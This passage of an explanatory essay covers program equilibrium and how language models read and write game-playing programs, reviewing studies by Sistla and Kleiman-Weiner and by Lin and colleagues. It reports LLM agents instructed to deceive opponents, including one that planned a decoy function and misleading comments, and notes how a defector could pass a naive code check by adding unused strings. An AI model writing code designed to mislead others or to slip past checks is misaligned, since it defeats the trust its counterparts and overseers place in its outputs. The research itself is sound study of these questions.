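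An example with invented numbers shows why the effect can be large. Suppose both players promise to cooperate if the other does, and a player who defects against a cooperator suffers a private loss $k$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 6.25. If a share $c$ of players keep the promise, keeping it yields $3c$ on average and breaking it yields $c(4-k)+(1-c)$. A player therefore keeps the promise if $k\ge 1/c$. In the most cooperative equilibrium, 80% of players keep it.

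Now let the payoff from defecting against a cooperator rise from 4 to 5. If everyone still expected 80% of players to keep their promises, 64% would. But players who expect more lying are less willing to risk getting 0, which leads to still more lying, and the share who keep their promises settles at about 55%.

### Can language models read a program correctly?

Programs that simulate their opponents or prove things about them need precise code. Language models can instead judge informally what a program will do, though they may be wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used a benchmark called SPARC to measure how often these judgments are right. A model reads each of 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

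The researchers also removed comments and class names, and in a harder version replaced nearly all the names in the code with random strings.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
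| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently follow the logic of the code, since scrambling the names hardly affects their scores. They do worse on programs that use random numbers. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

An error rate of 12% wouldn't necessarily prevent cooperation. The experiments use payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose two players each cooperate only if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgment is wrong 12% of the time. They get about 2.87 each in a single round. A player who always defects gets only 1.48, because the other player usually recognises this and defects too.

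But that calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for every program, and a player who wants to cheat will look for a program that others misread. The SPARC programs weren't written to fool a reader. The benchmark also doesn't test how a program responds to a defector, which is the most important question for program equilibrium. A program that always cooperates and one that retaliates against any defection both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both.

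### The programs that language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a Python program to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Before writing it, the agent saw the history of play and the opponent's program from the previous stage. During play, each program received the opponent's current code. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

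They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour.

Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group could mislead opponents through their code. A different model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs designed to mislead. The agents told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence.

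Simple score maximisers, cooperative agents and deceptive agents all generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The score maximisers and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative agents moderately, but deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents despite their instructions. In a simulation where successful types became more common, the score maximisers took over the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

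The agents responded to each other's programs. After the first stage, GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves used the opponent's code most in the first stage, and this use then fell sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves and don't need to read the opponent's code.

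One program from the Coin Game is a reply to a particular opponent rather than a contract that changes its action when the opponent's program changes. Its deceptive author noticed that the opponent always followed the same greedy rule, and wrote a program that predicts the opponent's next move from that rule and picks the best reply. The author planned to hide this with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished code contained neither. The program receives the opponent's current code but never uses it, so if the opponent had switched to a different rule, the program would have kept making predictions from the old one.

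### Cooperation without a deviation to punish

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models could avoid the fragility of the matching program. They asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without first agreeing on a text. Ten pairs played 20 rounds each, and 85.5% of their moves were cooperative. After a round in which both had cooperated, programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

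This shows that independently written programs can cooperate, but not that they cooperate because they recognise each other. The instructions suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive, which would produce the same result even if the programs never read each other's code. They also suggested counting how often the words for cooperating and defecting appear in the opponent's code. A defector could pass that test by adding a few unused strings. The programs faced only each other, so the experiment didn't test whether they would punish such an opponent.

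Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to search for good replies. Their method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, holds one player's program fixed while the model o4-mini writes a program for the other:

1. The model reads the fixed program and writes a reply.
2. A computer runs the reply, and reports any errors along with the moves and payoffs.
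3. An automated procedure uses this report to revise the model's instructions, and the model tries again.
4. After several attempts, the players swap roles.

When training ends, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff. The players reached the best outcome immediately in two simple coordination games and after one update in a third. In a harder game, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell later in training. The method returned the programs from the 16th step.

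Lin and colleagues present this as a practical form of program equilibrium, but the programs don't read each other when they play. Only the language model reads the opponent's code, while writing the reply. The players also receive the same payoff in the coordination games. In one, both get 11 if they both choose the first action and lose 30 if one of them switches to the second. Both choosing the first action is already a Nash equilibrium of the default game, so neither player needs a contract or a threat of punishment.

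### What would count as an equilibrium

To show that two programs form an equilibrium, one has to show that neither player can gain by switching to any other program. The simulation with three types of agent compares only the programs those agents wrote. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore call its stable states approximate program equilibria, but the comparison doesn't support even that.

Tit for tat shows how much such a comparison can miss. Two players who use it for ten rounds get 30 points each. Since both know which round is last, either could write a program that follows tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects, and so scores $9\times3+5=32$. Tit for tat can't punish this, because there is no eleventh round. A program that read its opponent's code could find the planned defection before play began and defect from the start, which would make the deviation unprofitable. But the agents'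 programs used this ability less as the stages went on.

The search method of Lin and colleagues could provide a better test. A researcher could fix a program that reads its opponent's code and have a language model look for the most profitable reply in the prisoner's dilemma. If a long search found nothing better than mutual cooperation, that would be evidence of an equilibrium, though not a proof. If the search found a program that the fixed one misread, the researcher would have an example of how to cheat it.
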